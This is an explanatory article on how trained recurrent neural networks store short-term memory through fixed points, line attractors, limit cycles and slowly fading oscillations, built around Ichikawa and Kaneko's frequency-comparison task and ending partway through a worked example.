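# How trained recurrent networks hold short-term memory in transient oscillations rather than fixed-point attractors

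## Recurrent networks, delay tasks and the two questions to ask of a memory

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units whose outputs feed back into the set as inputs. Because of this feedback, the network's activity can still reflect a signal that has ended, which is a form of short-term memory. Neuroscientists train small recurrent networks as models of working memory, the ability to hold a phone number or the pitch of a tone in mind for a few seconds. Once a network performs its task well, they can inspect every unit and connection, which nobody can yet do in a brain.

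Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to compare two signals and found that the activity kept oscillating after the first signal ended. The size of the oscillation carried the information about that signal. After a long enough wait, all the oscillations became alike and the information was lost. On the conventional account, by contrast, each remembered item has its own pattern of activity, and the network settles into that pattern and stays there for as long as the memory lasts.

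### The network equation

Most of the networks at issue follow the same equation, give or take a rearrangement:

dx/dt = −x + J tanh(x) + W_in u

z = W_out x

Here x is the network's *hidden state*, a list of the activities of all N units at one moment. Ichikawa and Kaneko used 256 units. The term −x is a leak that makes a unit's activity decay towards zero when there is no input, and the speed of that decay sets the unit of time. The function tanh squashes each activity into the range from −1 to 1, which limits how strongly a very active unit can drive its neighbours. The table J holds the connection strengths, with J_ij for the connection from unit j to unit i. The external input is u, and W_in distributes it over the units. The *readout* computes the output z as a sum of the activities weighted by W_out. Activities can be negative but firing rates cannot, so neuroscientists often take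 (1 + tanh x)/2 as the rate.

Training changes J, W_in and W_out, which then stay fixed, so the network's future depends on its current hidden state, x, and any future input. When there is no input, u is zero and the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + J tanh(x), which is the same whichever item the network is holding. The network can therefore retain a past input only as a difference in x. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, call the hidden state the "sole carrier of information across time".

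An input that stays on changes the rules governing a network's activity while it lasts. In some of the trained networks in *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, activity circled a closed loop while a cue was off, and switching the cue on moved it to a resting state.

Brains may also store recent events in brief changes to the connections between units. *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory* (2026) deals with this "activity-silent" memory, in which the changes made by a stimulus can bring the activity back later, even if the units have gone quiet in between. Ichikawa and Kaneko excluded this mechanism by holding all weights fixed after training. Here, too, "short-term memory" means only information held in the activity, not in weights that change during a trial.

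### Delay tasks and how training works

A delay task presents an input, removes it, and, after a wait called the *delay period*, requires an output that depends on that input. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) describes a simple version, delayed match-to-sample. A first cue, either −1 or +1, is presented and removed. After the delay, a second cue, also −1 or +1, is presented, and the output must indicate whether the two match. In the paper's networks, the hidden state settles at one of two points after the first cue and at one of four after the second, one for each pair of cues.

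Ichikawa and Kaneko's task has the same outline but uses a graded quantity instead of a binary one. The first signal is a slightly noisy sine wave with a frequency anywhere between 1 and 5 and a random starting phase. After a silent delay, the network receives a second sine wave, and its output must indicate which of the two had the higher frequency. The network therefore has to retain the first wave's frequency but not its phase.

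Researchers usually train such a network with backpropagation through time. They run the network on a batch of trials and score its outputs with a loss function. They then treat the run as a long chain of small steps and use the chain rule of calculus to work out how each weight affects the loss. They shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeat the process with a new batch. Ichikawa and Kaneko did this 3,000 times, with 50 trials each time.

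The part of the loss that measures success at the task depends only on the outputs, so it does not specify the path of the hidden state during the delay. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, study a minimal version of the task in which a pulse of size z enters a linear network and the output must equal z after a delay τ. At all other times the output may take any value. Many networks meet this condition with very different activity during the delay, so the people who train a network have to analyze it afterwards to learn how its memory works.

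### Terms for how the state moves

The hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and the path it follows over time is its *trajectory*. A *fixed point* is a state at which dx/dt is zero, like a marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl or balanced on top of a ball. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, to which nearby trajectories converge and where they stay. Of the marble's two fixed points, only the bottom of the bowl is an attractor.

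Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The system has three fixed points: (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). A state that starts near (1, ½) or (−1, −½) moves to that point. A state that starts near the origin almost always drifts towards one of those two attractors, and which one it reaches could store one bit. Storing a graded quantity would need something like a line attractor, a continuous line of fixed points, which exists only if the weights are very finely tuned.

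A *limit cycle* is an isolated closed loop that the state travels around forever. A stable limit cycle is also an attractor, although the state keeps moving. A pendulum clock is the usual example, since it returns to its old swing after a nudge. The *transient* is the part of a trajectory before it reaches an attractor, such as the marble's path while it is still rolling.

At a *slow point* the motion almost stops, as on a nearly level stretch of a slope. Sussillo and Barak have an example of this as well:

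dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

The system has two fixed points when a is slightly negative. They merge at a = 0 and disappear when a is positive. Trajectories still slow to a speed of about 0.7a near (½, ½), and take roughly 2π/√a units of time to get past, or about 63 units when a = 0.01.

Slow motion can also extend over a whole curve or surface. A *slow manifold* is a low-dimensional surface that trajectories reach quickly and then follow slowly. How slow the motion must be to hold a memory depends on the task. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) suggest that drift on a scale of 1,000 seconds or more has no practical effect on a memory that lasts up to a few tens of seconds.

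### Eigenvalues as decay and rotation

The *Jacobian* is the matrix that gives the rate of change of a small displacement of the hidden state. For the network above, its entry in row i and column j is J_ij tanh′(x_j), with 1 subtracted on the diagonal for the leak. The slope tanh′ is 1 when a unit is at zero and falls towards 0 as the unit saturates, so a small change in a saturated unit has almost no effect on the rest of the network. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian show which patterns of small displacement grow, shrink or rotate.

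Two units are enough to see how:

dx₁/dt = a x₁ − b x₂

dx₂/dt = b x₁ + a x₂

The eigenvalues are a + ib and a − ib. If r is the state's distance from the origin and θ is its angle, the equations become dr/dt = a r and dθ/dt = b, with the solution r(t) = r(0) e^(at) and θ(t) = θ(0) + bt. For negative a, the distance shrinks to about 37 per cent of its value every −1/a units of time. For positive b, the state completes a turn every 2π/b units of time. The real part of an eigenvalue determines the decay time, and the imaginary part determines the period.

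If a = −0.02 and b = 0.5, the decay time is 50 and the period is about 12.6. Over a delay of 30, the state completes more than two cycles and keeps 55 per cent of its amplitude. Because tanh(x) is close to x near zero, a two-unit network behaves this way there if each unit excites itself with strength 0.98, nearly cancelling its leak, and the cross-connections are 0.5 in one direction and −0.5 in the other. Without any connections, a is −1 and about one part in ten trillion of the signal remains after the same delay.

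At the boundary between decay and growth, the Jacobian has an eigenvalue with real part 0. Some papers leave out the leak and give the eigenvalues of the weight matrix, which puts the same boundary at 1. In Qian and Pehlevan's linear network, for example, activity decays if all the real parts are below 1. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* uses the same convention, and finds that networks whose activity decays at first can sustain it only after training has pushed a leading eigenvalue slightly above 1. Ichikawa and Kaneko's "Jacobi matrix" also omits the leak, despite its name, so 1 must be subtracted from its eigenvalues to get rates of growth or decay.

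In a nonlinear network all this holds only for small displacements from the fixed point, but it can still be informative farther away. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 different frequencies, chosen by a constant input. For each frequency they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the hidden state traced. The imaginary part of the eigenvalue at that point closely matched the target frequency, even though the state stayed far from the fixed point.

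Information fades, in the sense used here, when the differences that carry it shrink towards zero; otherwise it lasts. Suppose that in the two-unit system one signal leaves the state at distance 1 from the origin and another at distance 2. After a delay of 30 the distances are 0.55 and 1.10, and after 300 they are 0.0025 and 0.0050. The ratio is still two to one, and without noise a large enough readout weight could recover the difference. With any fixed amount of noise, no readout weight can do so once the delay is long enough.

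### Movement and permanence

Whether the network's state keeps moving during the delay and whether the information lasts forever are separate questions, so a memory held in moving activity isn't necessarily temporary, and activity can keep moving within an attractor.

Pals, Macke and Barak (2024), in *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, provide the clearest case. They gave their networks a reference oscillation and one of two brief stimuli, and trained them to produce an oscillation in step with the reference after one stimulus and opposite to it after the other. The trained networks had a separate limit cycle for each stimulus. The hidden state keeps moving, but it doesn't cross from one cycle to the other as long as the reference continues and the noise is small. Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks also oscillate, but all their trajectories approach the same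 limit cycle regardless of the first frequency.

| Mechanism | Does the state keep moving in the delay? | Does the information last for ever? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point, one per item | No | Yes | Sussillo and Barak: eight fixed points for the eight settings of three switches |
| Limit cycle, one per item | Yes | Yes | Pals and colleagues: two cycles for two stimuli |
| Slow point | Barely | No | Sussillo and Barak: a surface of slow points holds the last two input pulses |
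| Slowly fading oscillation | Yes | No | Ichikawa and Kaneko: amplitude holds a frequency |

In the last row, the information fades, but the oscillation doesn't have to. Its amplitude shrinks in the two-unit example but slowly grows in Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks, where the differences between trajectories disappear.

The row for limit cycles lists "one per item" because a single cycle shared by all items erases differences in amplitude. It preserves differences in phase, as Park and colleagues point out, since two states at different places on the loop keep their separation in time. But reading the phase requires knowing where the state would have been without the input, and that takes a second clock, such as the reference oscillation in the networks of Pals and colleagues.

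Real networks do not always fit neatly into one row of the table. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks on a pattern-matching task, stopped the trials at the end of the delay and let the networks run on without input. In 703 networks, the state stayed at a fixed point that represented the stimulus. In 534, the state travelled along a slow manifold during the delay, then moved on to a fixed point unrelated to the stimulus. This second mechanism belongs with the slow points in the table, although the activity of individual units visibly rose and fell. Another 182 networks approached a limit cycle, and 105 behaved differently for different stimuli.

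When Ghazizadeh and Ching lengthened the delay, only the group of 703 networks kept its performance intact. The limit-cycle networks lost the information, so the table groups them with Ichikawa and Kaneko's, despite their name. The proportions may not hold for other networks, because the training procedure explicitly encouraged a constant signal during the delay.

These differences can be invisible within a trial of ordinary length. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained networks to keep their output at zero for a set time and then switch it on. Some networks used slow points and others used a limit cycle, and both kinds produced the required sequence of activity. They differed only after the trial, when the networks with a limit cycle kept repeating the sequence and those with slow points settled down.

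Sussillo and Barak argue that few realistic tasks need infinite memory, so a slow point may be adequate. In their network with a surface of slow points, they had to simulate 1,000 seconds of activity to map the drift, whereas a normal trial took about 30 seconds.

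## How attractors hold a memory: points, lines and cycles

### Point attractors

A single unit that excites itself can hold one bit indefinitely. Suppose its activity follows

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + u

Without input, this unit has fixed points at 0 and at about 1.92 and −1.92. Near zero the self-excitation is twice as strong as the leak, so any small displacement grows. At the outer two points tanh has nearly levelled off, so the eigenvalue is −0.83 and a small displacement shrinks to 37 per cent every 1.2 units of time. Every positive starting value ends at 1.92 and every negative one at −1.92. The set of states that lead to an attractor is its *basin*, and here the boundary between the two basins is at zero.

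An input writes the bit by pushing the state across the boundary. If the unit starts at x = −1.92, its feedback opposes a positive input, with a maximum strength of 0.53 at x = −0.88. An input of 0.5 therefore can't flip the unit however long it lasts, but an input of 0.6 can if it lasts long enough. Afterwards, the stored bit can be read from the sign of x alone.

Noise too weak to push the state across the boundary has no lasting effect. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021), a neuroscience review, describes discrete attractors as continually erasing noise, so the stored item doesn't drift. A large enough fluctuation can still push the state into the wrong basin, where the error is just as stable. The unit also loses every distinction within a basin. If inputs of 1 and 3 both send it to 1.92, they can't be told apart from its state once it settles there.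 Storing finer distinctions takes more attractors, and packing them closer together reduces the noise each one can tolerate.

Experiments on mice are consistent with this. Khona and Fiete describe a task in which a mouse had to remember for about a second which of two responses to make. As it waited, activity in a premotor area moved towards one of two states. When experimenters disturbed the activity during the delay, it either recovered or jumped to the other state, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong response. The mice had trained for a long time on exactly two choices, so the two attractors may be a product of the task.

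Delayed match-to-sample requires the network to update its memory twice, once for each cue. The networks in *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* have 200 units, 80 per cent excitatory and 20 per cent inhibitory, and receive two 250-millisecond cues separated by a 250-millisecond delay. The readout is a weighted sum that must separate the two final states for matching cues from the two for non-matching cues. This constrains where the attractors can lie. If the four states formed a flat square, with the first cue along one side and the second along the other, the matching pairs would occupy opposite corners, and no weighted sum could separate them from the non-matching pairs. The network's nonlinear dynamics have to move the four states out of that arrangement.

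A strongly attracting point also protects the memory of the first cue during the delay but makes it hard for the second cue to move the state afterwards. The paper therefore argues that the fixed points must be only weakly stable, with their slowest eigenvalues just below zero. Training with random noise appears to produce this weak stability without careful tuning. Chotibut (2025) reports that such noise lengthened the time constants of the inhibitory units, slowed the decay of stimulus-specific activity and improved performance on the task. With moderate noise, inhibition became roughly ten times slower than excitation. In the random-matrix analysis, the slow inhibitory units account for a cluster of eigenvalues near the boundary of stability.

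Some trained networks that seem to use point attractors don't have exact ones. *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) examined slow points in networks that had to remember a stimulus's class. The faster the state moved at a class's slow point, the less likely the network was to remember that class over a long delay. This held on delayed match-to-sample for two architectures, with ten networks of each. In *A ghost mechanism* (2025), networks trained on a task with two possible responses acquired an attractor for each response and later in training developed extended slow regions. Both results suggest that how fast the state moves can be as informative as a list of exact fixed points.

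### Line attractors and the zero eigenvalue

To hold a graded quantity, such as the position of the eyes, a network needs states that stay wherever the input leaves them. Ságodi and colleagues give an example with two units:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Each unit has a constant drive of 1 and inhibits the other. While both activities are between 0 and 1, the two right-hand sides are the same, 1 − x₁ − x₂, and any state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a fixed point. The reason is easier to see in terms of the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂:

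ds/dt = −2(s − 1)

dd/dt = 0

The eigenvalues are −2 and 0. Because of the negative eigenvalue, the sum returns to 1 after any disturbance. Because the other is zero, the difference d does not decay and can store any value from −1 to 1. Both connections are inhibitory, but together they create positive feedback that sustains the activity. When one unit's activity rises, it suppresses the other unit, which then suppresses the first less.

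An input that excites the first unit and inhibits the second by the same amount u changes the difference d = x₁ − x₂ at a rate of 2u. A pulse of strength 0.1 that lasts 2 units of time therefore moves d by 0.4, and the readout recovers d by subtracting x₂ from x₁. Neuroscientists call such a circuit an *integrator* because it adds up its input over time. According to Khona and Fiete, the brain's eye-position circuit turns brief commands to move the eyes into a steady signal that holds them in place, even in the dark.

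If both inhibitory connections are weakened from 1 to 0.99, the difference follows dd/dt = −0.01d. Every stored value then decays towards zero with a time constant of 100, leaving a single point attractor in the middle. If the connections are 1.01 instead, the difference grows until the state reaches one of the two ends, and the network can store only one bit. With the connections at 1, raising the constant drive of one unit by 0.01 makes every value drift in the same direction. Almost any small random change to the weights or drives has one of these effects. This sensitivity is called the *fine-tuning problem*.

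When a line attractor relies on feedback to cancel decay, the memory lasts roughly as long as the feedback's time constant divided by the fractional error in the feedback's strength. With a time constant of 100 milliseconds, the error must be no more than 1 per cent for a memory to last 10 seconds. *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks* gives the same 1 per cent limit for errors in the weights of the eye-position circuit.

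A circular quantity, such as the direction an animal is facing, calls for a *ring attractor*, whose fixed points form a closed loop. Models usually arrange the units in a circle, with excitation between neighbours and inhibition between more distant units. This produces a bump of activity that can rest anywhere on the circle, because the pattern of connections is the same at every position. The weights must be finely tuned to keep this symmetry. Ságodi and colleagues added small random weights to a six-unit model of the fruit fly's compass and found that the continuous ring broke up into between 2 and 12 separate fixed points.

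Some systems avoid or correct the imbalance. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent architecture with special storage units. Park and colleagues point out that each unit in the original version had a built-in line attractor that no adjustable weight could destroy. Brains may instead use errors to retune their circuits. Khona and Fiete describe experiments in which a moving visual surround made the eyes seem to slip, which changed the strength of feedback in the eye-position circuit. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* suggests that visual error signals to the cerebellum might drive this tuning.

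Even with perfect tuning, noise would still corrupt the memory. Suppose each unit in the two-unit example receives independent white noise of strength σ. The restoring force limits the variance of the sum to σ²/2. No such force acts on the difference, so its variance grows as 2σ²t. With σ = 0.01, the typical error in the sum stays at 0.007, but the error in the difference reaches 0.14 after 100 units of time and 0.45 after 1,000, on a scale of only −1 to 1.

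The same random walk may be visible when people try to look at one spot and their eyes still wander slightly. *Fixational drift is driven by diffusive dynamics in central neural circuitry* attributes this wandering to noise that accumulates along a line attractor. *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory* likewise treats any noise in the activity as a cause of diffusion along the stored values.

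Noise corrupts the stored value less in larger networks. If N units have independent noise and the attractor has K dimensions, the variance after time T is proportional to KT/N, according to Khona and Fiete. Most of the noise pushes the network's state off the attractor, and the dynamics correct those deviations. A hundred times as many units should therefore make the typical error ten times smaller. Adding units does not by itself correct systematic drift caused by badly tuned weights.

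### How close to a line is close enough

The case against line attractors depends on the assumption that a memory must last forever. Ságodi and colleagues agree that changing the weights almost always destroys an exact continuous attractor, but argue that something just as useful survives. They rely on a theorem about *normally hyperbolic* attractors, where nearby states return to the attractor at a definite rate and states on the attractor don't move. If such an attractor is also bounded and the dynamics are smooth enough, a sufficiently small change leaves a nearby slow manifold of the same shape.

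This is what happens in the two-unit example when the inhibition falls to 0.99. States still return to the line about as quickly as before, while the stored difference drifts at no more than 0.01 per unit of time. Ságodi and colleagues turn this into a general bound on the error:

average error after time t ≤ t × greatest speed on the manifold

In the example, the bound limits the loss from a stored difference of 1 to 0.1 over a delay of 10 time units. The actual loss is 0.095. After 1,000 time units, the difference has practically disappeared, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

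They also prove that, conversely, if the motion on a slow, attracting manifold never exceeds some speed, a change to the dynamics no larger than that speed can turn the manifold into an exact continuous attractor. The greatest speed on the manifold therefore measures how far the network is from a continuous attractor, whatever fixed points it has.

To see whether training finds such solutions, they trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and the related gated recurrent units (GRUs) either to track head direction from angular velocity or to remember a target's position on a circle. They trained ten networks for each combination of architecture, activation function and size. Most of the solutions they examined had a slow ring, usually with stable fixed points separated by unstable ones, though a few had limit cycles instead.

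Some networks that tracked head direction performed equally well over the 256 time steps used in training but very differently afterwards. If the ring has fixed points, the stored angle eventually settles at one of them, so networks with more fixed points make smaller errors in the long run. If the ring is a limit cycle, the error can reach half a turn.

The researchers added noise to the hidden state during training, which favours manifolds that attract nearby states from the sides, and used a linear readout, which rules out some other mechanisms. Their theorem describes what lies near a continuous attractor. As they acknowledge, it doesn't exclude good solutions elsewhere, so it can't show that every graded memory must take this form.

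Models of eye position have long used approximate line attractors. *Stability of the Memory Eye Position in a Recurrent Network* describes a network whose designers tuned the feedback to produce a one-dimensional set of states with very little drift. More recent networks come close to a continuous attractor without hand-tuning. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), networks with divisive normalization, in which the activity of a population scales down each unit's response, learned to remember a target's position. The greatest speed along their slow manifolds was only about 0.001 to 0.0001, and this held across network sizes and random starting weights. For a task with a known, finite delay, the fine-tuning objection to continuous attractors seems much weaker than it first appears.

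### Separate limit cycles for separate items

In the networks of Pals, Macke and Barak, each of the two stimuli had its own limit cycle, one in phase with the reference oscillation and the other in antiphase. The trials lasted only 0.8 seconds, with stimuli of 125 to 175 milliseconds, so Pals and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that the observed loops were long transients.

They made the networks easier to analyze by restricting the connection matrix to rank two, so two coordinates are enough to describe the recurrent activity of all 512 units. The reference signal during training was a recording from a rat's hippocampus, filtered so that its main rhythm was around 8 cycles per second. For the analysis, they replaced it with a pure sine wave. The phase of this wave, or the point it has reached in its cycle, is the third coordinate, and the three coordinates together determine what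 the system does next.

They next recorded the state once per reference cycle, always at the same phase. A *Poincaré map* takes each recorded state to the next. A trajectory that repeats every cycle is in the same state each time it is recorded, so a limit cycle becomes a fixed point of the map. They started the system from 16 different states, and each trajectory converged on one of two such points. They confirmed that both were stable by calculating the *Floquet multipliers*, the factors by which small displacements change over a cycle. A limit cycle is stable when all of these factors have magnitude less than 1.

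A simplified equation for the phase difference ψ between the network's oscillation and the reference shows how the memory works:

dψ/dt = −K sin(2ψ) − c sin(ψ)

K is the strength of the coupling to the reference, and c is the stimulus, positive for one item and negative for the other. With no stimulus, ψ has stable values at 0 and at half a cycle, and unstable ones midway between them. If c is greater than 2K, only ψ = 0 is stable, and the oscillation shifts into phase with the reference. When the stimulus ends, half a cycle becomes stable again, but ψ is already in the basin of attraction of the correct value. Pals and colleagues found the same sequence in the trained network. A strong enough stimulus made the wrong cycle unstable, and both cycles were stable again once the stimulus was removed.

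Relative to the reference, then, the memory is a pair of point attractors. Noise along a free-running limit cycle accumulates as it does along a line attractor, and Khona and Fiete note that the resulting timing error grows with the square root of elapsed time. In the phase-locked network, the coupling reduces this error by correcting small shifts in timing relative to the reference.

In the two coordinates of recurrent activity, the two loops nearly overlap and differ only in when the state reaches each point. Adding the reference phase as a third coordinate separates them into two linked rings. Some networks instead learned loops in different places, with different average activity for each item, so a readout could identify the item without comparing phases. The solution a network learned depended on its starting weights and the training setup.

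The memory fails if the reference changes too much. At some combinations of its frequency and amplitude, only one of the two cycles is stable, or neither is, so the network can no longer distinguish the items. Low frequencies work only if the amplitude is also low. The paper also extends the mechanism to four stimuli.

The task required an oscillating output, so we can't infer from this result how common such cycles are in other tasks. However, Kurtkaya and colleagues also found limit cycles in tasks without a rhythm.

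### Why a good memory can be hard to learn

A network may be able to store an item without being able to learn to do so by gradient descent. Park, Ságodi and Sokół base their case for oscillations on this difference. During training, an error at a late time t₁ has to show how the hidden state at an earlier time t₀ should have been different. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂x(t₀) = ∂L/∂x(t₁) × ∂x(t₁)/∂x(t₀)

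where L is the loss. The last factor is the effect of a small change in the earlier state on the later one. If it shrinks towards zero, the gradient vanishes and the weights receive almost no useful correction. If it grows without limit, the gradient explodes and training becomes erratic.

In the self-exciting unit, a small displacement near either attractor decays exponentially at a rate of 0.83, so after a delay of 30 time units only about one part in a hundred billion remains. The unit still holds the bit because it stays in the correct basin. But the gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so the contraction that protects the bit from noise also nearly eliminates the gradient needed to learn across the delay.

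This helps explain why weakly stable points might be easier to train. With an eigenvalue of −0.02, about 55 per cent of a small change would remain after the same delay. But any point attractor with a negative eigenvalue eventually blocks the signal. Park and colleagues suggest that networks relying on such attractors may need noise or other learning rules as well as gradients.

*Lyapunov exponents* describe the general case. They are the long-run rates at which small displacements grow or shrink in different directions. A negative exponent makes the gradient vanish in that direction, and a positive one makes it explode. With a zero exponent, the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes exponentially fast. A line attractor has one zero exponent, for displacements along the line, but a small change in the weights usually makes it nonzero.

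A stable limit cycle has a zero Lyapunov exponent, which stays at zero under small changes to the weights because the cycle persists, though its shape or period may change. Two states on the cycle stay the same time apart, so the displacement between them repeats on every turn. The gradient along the cycle therefore also repeats and does not vanish.

Each independent oscillator adds one zero exponent, up to one for every two units. The oscillators' combined state moves on a torus, the surface of a doughnut or its higher-dimensional equivalent. If their periods have no common multiple, the combined state never exactly repeats, and the motion is called *quasi-periodic*.

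It follows from the mathematics that gradients vanish at point attractors and persist along limit cycles. It is a conjecture that periodic and quasi-periodic attractors are the only robust dynamics that can carry learning signals indefinitely, and another that brains use oscillations for this purpose. The robustness of the torus is also limited, because even weak coupling can synchronize oscillators with similar periods. Park and colleagues note that complete synchrony leaves only one zero Lyapunov exponent.

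The experiments support the narrower claim that starting with oscillations seems to help networks learn. Simple networks and GRUs were initialized as collections of two-unit oscillators, and training could then change all the weights. On two of four benchmarks, including one that required copying a sequence after a delay, only these networks learned reliably. On the other two, they learned faster and reached better solutions. But training often ended in solutions that no longer oscillated, so the oscillations may not have stored anything after learning.

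Storing a memory in the phase of a cycle also leads to a version of the fine-tuning problem. A second oscillator can provide the reference for measuring phase, but if its period differs by 1 per cent, the two will be half a cycle apart after about 50 cycles. Park and colleagues suggest that fixed delays in nerve fibres could keep two biological oscillators matched, and build a model of head-direction memory on that assumption. Pals and colleagues' network avoids the problem by locking to its reference, but as a result it stores discrete items instead of a continuous phase difference.

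Park and colleagues analyze networks that receive only weak input, in the limit of infinitely long times. They justify the infinite-time limit by arguing that typical systems approach their attractors quickly, "without a long transient behavior". Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks are an exception because they hold memories during a long approach to an attractor.

### Retrieval after the attractor has gone

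Transients can also matter in the Hopfield network, which textbooks usually present as the standard example of memory in point attractors. Its designer chooses P patterns of activity and builds each connection from the products of the activities that the patterns assign to the two units:

J_ij = (1/P-independent scale) × Σ ξ_i ξ_j

The scale, which does not depend on P, is N, the number of units. The sum runs over all the patterns, and ξ_i is the activity that a pattern assigns to unit i. Units that are active together in a pattern therefore excite each other, and a state that resembles the pattern moves closer to it. The other patterns interfere more as their number rises. In the classic version with two-valued units, the attractors near the patterns vanish abruptly once there are more than about 0.14 patterns per unit.

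Clark (2026), in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, tracked how networks with graded activity approach their final state. The limit for these networks is about 0.13 patterns per unit. Clark started each network in a noisy version of one pattern and measured its *overlap* with that pattern, where 1 is a perfect match. Below the limit, networks that started close enough to the pattern settled at an overlap near 1. Above it, the overlap still rose quickly, often to a high value, but then declined slowly. Simulations with 20,000 units and 0.20 patterns per unit agreed with the theory.

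These networks have an energy that always decreases, like the height of a marble rolling downhill. Clark found that the energy fell quickly while the overlap rose and slowly while the overlap declined. The valley around the pattern had disappeared, but a nearly flat stretch remained and slowed the state there. The same slowing occurred below the storage limit when a network started outside the pattern's basin, so it doesn't require an overloaded network.

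The weights store the patterns themselves, while the activity temporarily holds which pattern the starting state resembled. This differs from holding a new input in activity alone. The timing of the readout also matters more than it does with an attractor, which can be read at any sufficiently late moment. An overloaded network has a best moment to read the pattern, and it comes latest for starting states of intermediate quality, because a very good start gains little from waiting and a very poor one never gets close enough to the pattern for the slow region to help.

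## How the amplitude of a transient oscillation holds a memory

The trained networks of Ichikawa and Kaneko hold the first frequency in the frequency-comparison task in the amplitude of an oscillation that is still converging to a limit cycle. This frequency changes from trial to trial and can take any value between 1 and 5, so it can't be stored in the weights the way a Hopfield network stores its patterns.

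### The task and the score

Each signal has the form

u(t) = sin(ωt + φ) + noise

where ω is the frequency in radians per unit of time, φ is the starting phase and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. During training, the first signal lasts between 13 and 17 units of time and the delay between 25 and 35. In tests, the first signal lasts 15 units, the delay 30 and the second signal 15. The delay therefore runs from time 15 to time 45, and the answer is due at time 60. The first signal completes about 2.4 cycles at the lowest frequency and about 12 at the highest.

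The network has two outputs, z₁ and z₂, which give the probability p that the first frequency was the higher one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)))

The loss is large when the correct answer has a low probability at the end of the second signal. It also includes a small penalty on large weights, which keeps training stable. Training can shape the oscillation itself, unlike in *reservoir computing*, which keeps the recurrent connections fixed and trains only the readout.

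The two frequencies in every training pair differed by at least 1. Ichikawa and Kaneko tested the network on 50 pairs whose frequencies could differ by any amount. It was correct more than 95 per cent of the time when the frequencies differed by more than 1, and less often when they were closer.

This score is weaker evidence of memory than it may appear. If the frequencies are spread evenly between 1 and 5 and each pair differs by at least 1, a network could ignore the first signal, choose the second whenever its frequency is above 3, and still be right for eight out of nine pairs, or 89 per cent. The states at the end of the trial are better evidence. They vary smoothly with the difference between the two frequencies, and a flat plane separates the states for one answer from those for the other. A network that had lost the first frequency could not produce this arrangement.

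### Following one trial

Ichikawa and Kaneko visualized the activity of 256 units using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. They measured the amplitude of the oscillation as the hidden state's distance from the origin, the norm |x|, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activities.

When the first signal ends at time 15, the states for 50 different first frequencies lie along a winding curve, and their amplitude, measured by the norm, does not yet rise or fall consistently with frequency. Over the next 30 units of time, the state moves onto a low-dimensional surface that contains a limit cycle and circles there with a slowly growing amplitude. By time 45, amplitude and first frequency have a strong negative correlation, so a higher first frequency means a smaller oscillation.

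The leak may contribute to this direction. An unconnected leaky unit responds to a sine wave of frequency ω with amplitude 1/√(1 + ω²), which is 0.71 at the lowest frequency and 0.20 at the highest. But this filtering can't be the whole explanation, because the norm was not yet in order when the signal ended.

The second signal then pushes the state along the third principal component, in a direction that depends on the amplitude. Ichikawa and Kaneko describe this direction inconsistently. They first write that the state moves in the positive direction if the second frequency is higher. They then describe a test with the second frequency fixed at 3, in which the state moves upwards if the amplitude is small, and a small amplitude means that the second frequency is lower. The inconsistency matters little for the mechanism, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and the two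 answers correspond to opposite movements in both descriptions.

The test used six first frequencies from 1.5 to 4.5 and measured the movement from time 45 to time 46. By time 46, a wave of frequency 3 has completed slightly less than half a cycle. The result therefore shows that the stored amplitude affects the response from the start, but it does not show that the network has already compared the frequencies. If it had, the amplitude at which the push reverses would change with the second frequency, and the test used only one second frequency. The arrangement of states at time 60 is stronger evidence that the network completes the comparison by the end of the trial.

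In an October 2020 draft of the paper, Ichikawa and Kaneko explained the comparison differently. They wrote that the two frequencies vary the state along perpendicular directions, so the final states form a two-dimensional surface that a plane can divide by the difference in frequency. Both accounts may be right, since one concerns the start of the second signal and the other its end.

### A worked example

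A system with two variables shows how an amplitude can hold a quantity even as the oscillation grows. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from the trained networks. Let r be the distance from the centre and θ the angle:

dr/dt = εr(1 − r²)

dθ/dt = ω₀

The angle advances at a steady rate ω₀. When ε is positive, the centre is an unstable fixed point and the circle r = 1 is a stable limit cycle. *On the Concept of Dynamical Reduction* (Kuramoto and Nakao, 2019) explains that this type of equation, called the Stuart–Landau equation, describes many systems in which a resting state has just become unstable and given way to a small oscillation.

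The amplitude at time t is

r(t) = 1 / √(1 + (1/r(0)² − 1) e^(−2εt))

Suppose that ε = 0.01 and that, at the start of the delay, the state has amplitude 0.2 after a high frequency and 0.5 after a low frequency.

| Time since the start of the delay | Amplitude after the high frequency | Amplitude after the low frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
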